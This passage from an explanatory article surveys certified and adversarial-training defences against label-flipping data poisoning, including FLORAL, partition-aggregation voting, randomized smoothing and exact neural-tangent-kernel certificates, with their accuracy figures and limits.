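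## Training methods that limit the damage

Label audits and comparisons between labellers miss some flips, so a developer may want a training method that still works when wrong labels remain. Adversarial training exposes a model to simulated attacks in the hope that it will cope with real ones. Other methods provide a certificate, which is a proof that a particular prediction would stay the same if an attacker flipped any set of training labels up to a stated number.

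### Training against a simulated attacker

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) proposes FLORAL, a method that trains a support vector machine against a simulated attacker. Training gives each support vector a weight, up to a fixed limit, and every other example a weight of zero. Each round has four steps.

1. The simulated attacker ranks the training examples by their current weights and makes a shortlist of the highest.
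2. It picks some of the shortlist at random (half of it, in the experiments) and flips their labels.
3. The trainer adjusts all the weights slightly to fit the altered labels better.
4. The trainer corrects the weights so that each is within its limits and both classes have the same total weight.

The next round starts from the original labels, with new flips chosen for the new weights. Over many rounds, the boundary should depend less on any small group of labels.

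The training data may already contain labels that a real attacker flipped. With two classes, flipping a wrong label again corrects it, and Bal and colleagues report that the method repaired 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels this way. A wrongly labelled easy example tends to get a high weight, which probably explains why the simulated attacker often picks it.

They tested the method on an artificial set of 2,000 points in two crescent shapes ("moons") and on 50,000 film reviews. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five runs. The last column shows the best result among the other defences. For the moons, that comparison also includes two neural networks.

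| Data and share of labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary support vector machine | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons, none | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Moons, 10% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Moons, 20% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 85.3% |
| Moons, 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 72.1% |
| Film reviews, 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Film reviews, 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 85.9% |

FLORAL clearly helped on the moons dataset when at least 20% of the labels were wrong. On the reviews, its adversarial training added only about half a point of accuracy when 40% of the labels were flipped. FLORAL, which classified features from the language model RoBERTa, scored about nine points higher than RoBERTa alone (77.2%), but an ordinary support vector machine using the same kind of features gained nearly as much.

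Bal and colleagues also prove that training converges to an equilibrium of the contest if it starts close enough to one. The proof does not bound the damage from a real attacker, who may choose flips by a different rule.

### Voting among models with separate labels

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) includes a method for label flipping that limits the effect of each flip by dividing the labels among many models.

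1. Sort the training images by their pixel values and deal them out into equal parts, ignoring the labels.
2. Learn features from all the images without using any labels.
3. Train one model per part, using these features and only that part's labels.
4. Let every model vote on a new image and choose the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, choose the one that comes first in a fixed list.

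Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, 150 for "truck" and 100 for "deer". Each label belongs to one part, so a flip can change only one model. At worst that model switches from "truck" to "deer", which narrows the gap by two votes. After 24 flips, the vote is still at least 126 to 124 for "truck". A 25th flip could produce a tie, so the certificate is for 24 flips, or 25 if "truck" comes first in the list. In general, if the top two classes have n₁ and n₂ votes, the certified number of flips is

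r = (n₁ − n₂ − t)/2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The proof holds even against an attacker who knows every detail of the system.

The guarantee would fail if the labels affected how the images were divided, because a flip could then move an image from one part to another and change two models. Training on the same data must also produce exactly the same model, so Levine and Feizi fix the order of the examples and the random seeds.

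Even a unanimous vote cannot certify more flips than half the number of models. Adding models raises this limit but leaves each with fewer labels to train on. In the table, "certified flips" is the number of flips at which half the test images are still correctly classified and certified. The total training times are calculated from the reported time per model on one graphics processor and exclude the time spent learning features.

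| Data | Models | Labels per model | Clean accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Certified flips | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 47 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 | 1.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 5.5 hours |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 | 3 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 | 8 hours |

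Going from 50 to 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by less than two points and raised the certified number almost sixteenfold. Such small models work this well only because the shared features already separate the classes, which requires trustworthy images. Against an attacker who can also add or remove images, Levine and Feizi had to train each model only on its own part of the data. With 50 models, the vote was then right 70.2% of the time, and the certified number was nine additions or removals. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends this version by using each example to train several models, in a planned pattern.

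Voting works badly when there are few labels to split among the models. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, give the example of Cora-ML, a citation network with seven classes. Splitting its 843 training labels among 80 models leaves each with about ten. The vote was right only about 40% of the time, compared with 79% for a single model trained on all the labels.

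They remedy this by adding guessed labels to each part. They first pass the known labels along the citations to neighbouring items, then train a neural network and add its most confident predictions. The guesses in a part depend only on that part's labels, so a flip still affects only one vote. This typically brought accuracy back to between 70% and 80%. The method relies on linked items usually belonging to the same class, which is not true of every linked dataset.

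### Training under random flips

Another way to get a certificate is to add more wrong labels. Imagine training a classifier many times on the same data, each time after flipping every label at random with probability *q*, and letting the resulting classifiers vote. If nearly all of them agree despite the random flips, a few deliberate ones cannot change the majority. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this idea into a bound. If a share *p* of the classifiers choose the winning answer and there are two classes, the answer survives any *r* deliberate flips as long as

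r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q))

The numerator grows as the vote becomes more one-sided. The denominator reflects how much one deliberate flip stands out among the random ones, and it shrinks as *q* approaches one half. The table shows the certified number for a few values.

| Chance of a random flip | 99% of classifiers agree | 99.9999% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 flips | 3 flips |
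| 30% | 4 flips | 18 flips |
| 40% | 19 flips | 76 flips |

With more random flips, the same level of agreement certifies a prediction against more malicious flips, but the classifiers also disagree more often, so the best setting depends on the data. In a test on pictures of dogs and fish, Rosenfeld and colleagues flipped each label with a probability of only 1 in 10,000. By the formula, certifying 23 flips at that rate requires the chance of a different answer to be below about 1 in 10¹⁸⁴, which is too small to establish by training classifiers and counting votes.

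They avoid the counting by using a linear classifier. Its score for a new picture is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the pictures' features. They can therefore calculate a limit on the chance that random flips would change the answer, without training on any randomly flipped labels. This makes the certificate certain rather than just very probable, and on most of the data sets, computing it took about as long as an ordinary prediction. The features can come from a deep network, provided that the network was trained without the flipped labels.

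The dog and fish data had 1,800 training pictures. Against an undefended classifier, a simple attack could change more than 99% of the predictions with at most 23 flips each, or 1.3% of the labels. At 23 flips, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3%, the share of test pictures it both classified correctly and certified. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips. Voting among 1,000 models later reached 50% certified accuracy at more than twice as many flips. Smoothing lowered clean accuracy moderately, from 99.1% to 94.5%, for telling handwritten ones from sevens. The drop was severe for all ten digits, where Levine and Feizi put clean accuracy below 60%.

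### Exact certificates

Both voting and smoothing can understate how robust a prediction is. A picture certified for 24 flips might keep the same prediction under any 60, because a single flip often leaves a model's vote unchanged. An exact certificate gives the largest number of flips that is guaranteed not to change the prediction, so some set with one more flip would change it.

Checking every possible set of label flips would mean retraining the model for each one. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) avoid this by studying infinitely wide networks, an idealisation in which each layer has unlimited units. Such a network, trained with a suitable penalty, behaves exactly like a support vector machine with a fixed measure of similarity between examples, the neural tangent kernel. They can therefore combine the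 attacker's choice of flips and the training into one optimisation problem, which standard software can solve exactly. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of labels, and Gosch and colleagues put the practical limit at 100 to 200 labels.

One experiment used the two largest classes of Cora-ML and only 20 labelled items, so a single flip changed 5% of the labels. With one flip, certified accuracy was 79.1% for the most robust design, 52.8% for another, and 22.7% for a network that did not use the citations. With four flips, no prediction had a certificate.

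That result assumes the attacker can choose a new set of flips for each prediction. A real attacker has to choose one set for all of them, so Sabanayagam and colleagues also calculated how many predictions would survive the worst single set. At four flips, over 40% survived in every design they compared, even though an attacker targeting any one prediction could change it with four flips. The figures for voting and smoothing rest on the same assumption, so they too may exaggerate the harm that one attack could do to a whole test set.

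*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster calculation for some wide networks. If the limit on each training example's weight is low enough, every example gets the same weight, whatever its label. The score for a new input is then a sum of the training labels, each multiplied by its example's similarity to the input.

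Suppose five training examples contribute +4, +3, +2, +2 and −1 to the score for "spam", a total of 10. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the first lowers the total to 2, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −4, which changes the prediction. No single flip can do that, so the prediction is certified against exactly one flipped label. For larger data sets, a program only needs to sort the contributions and flip them in order from the largest until the prediction changes.

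This makes exact certificates possible for all 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10. A single wide network retained some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas voting among 1,000 models cannot certify any prediction beyond 500 flips.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also use the calculation to improve certificates for voting. If the attacker in the 150 to 100 vote needed three flips to change any one model, moving 25 votes would take 75 flips, so the certificate would rise from 24 to at least 74. For ensembles with more than two classes, the calculation gives upper and lower bounds, which were nearly identical in the tests.

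With one type of wide network on CIFAR-10, the median certified guarantee was 219 flipped labels with ten models and 173 with 1,000. The researchers conclude that strong guarantees don't require so many models. This is convincing for the networks they used, whose training strongly limits the influence of individual labels. But Levine and Feizi reached a median of 392 with 1,000 simpler models, even though their median included all test images and the newer one includes only those classified correctly. Dividing the labels among many models can therefore still be worthwhile with other types of model.

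The improved certificates also take longer to compute. For CIFAR-10, the average time per image rose from about 5 seconds with 50 models to nearly 2 minutes with 500, while the original method only counts votes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the accuracy of their networks as competitive, but Gosch and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, say the faster calculation reduces clean accuracy.

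A more basic limitation is that the certificate assumes an infinitely wide network, which no real network is. The difference between a real network's output and the idealised one shrinks with high probability as the network gets wider, but it doesn't disappear. For a real network, the certificate is therefore an approximation, not a strict proof.

### Certified budgets and real data sets

Certified guarantees cover only attacks that flip a small fraction of the labels. On CIFAR-10, only half of the test images are guaranteed to be classified correctly when up to 392 labels, or 0.8%, are flipped. BadLabel flipped at least 20% of the labels.

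Collecting more data raises the number of certified flips but not necessarily their share. If each model needs *n* labels, a data set of *N* labels can supply *N*/*n* models, which can certify at most *N*/(2*n*) flips. That is 1/(2*n*) of the data, whatever the value of *N*. With 50 labels per model, the limit is 1%. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, voting among models that learn from as few labels as possible comes within a constant factor of the best achievable robustness.

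Methods that need fewer labels can therefore certify predictions against a larger share of flipped labels. For handwritten ones and sevens, Levine and Feizi certified every correctly classified picture, 95.5% of the test set, against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. This is 46% of the labels, close to the 50% ceiling for models that each learn from one label. These digits are so easy to separate by shape that the labels may be needed only to identify which group is which, and few practical tasks are that easy.

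A certificate that covers only a small number of flips can still protect against a realistic attack. The traffic-sound attack used 48 flips, and the corner-patch version of FLIP succeeded on 95% of trucks with 300 flips. A certificate also works well with a cap on the number of labels each contributor can supply. If no account can supply more than 100 labels, a prediction certified for 392 flips is safe from any three accounts working together, though not from thousands.

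### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate doesn't require clean training data. If an attacker has already flipped 20 labels and the certificate covers 24, the prediction is the same as it would have been without the attack. But the developer has to assume that the attacker flipped no more than 24, because the certificate doesn't show how many labels are wrong.

The answer can also be wrong without any attack. Suppose a data set contains 150 fake invoices from one supplier, and the developer divides it among 250 models. Most models will see one of these invoices or none. If the invoices otherwise look like ordinary business mail, all 250 models may vote "legitimate". The certificate would guarantee this wrong answer against at least 124 flips, even though a single model trained on all the labels might have got it right. Published figures for certified accuracy count only correct answers,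 but a developer classifying new mail doesn't know which answers are correct.

Each certificate applies to one input. In a backdoor attack, a picture of a truck with the trigger is a different input from the same picture without it, and the vote on it may be much closer. High certified accuracy on ordinary pictures therefore doesn't show how many pictures with an unknown trigger would be safe. The system can still count the votes on each picture as it arrives and send pictures with a narrow margin to a person.
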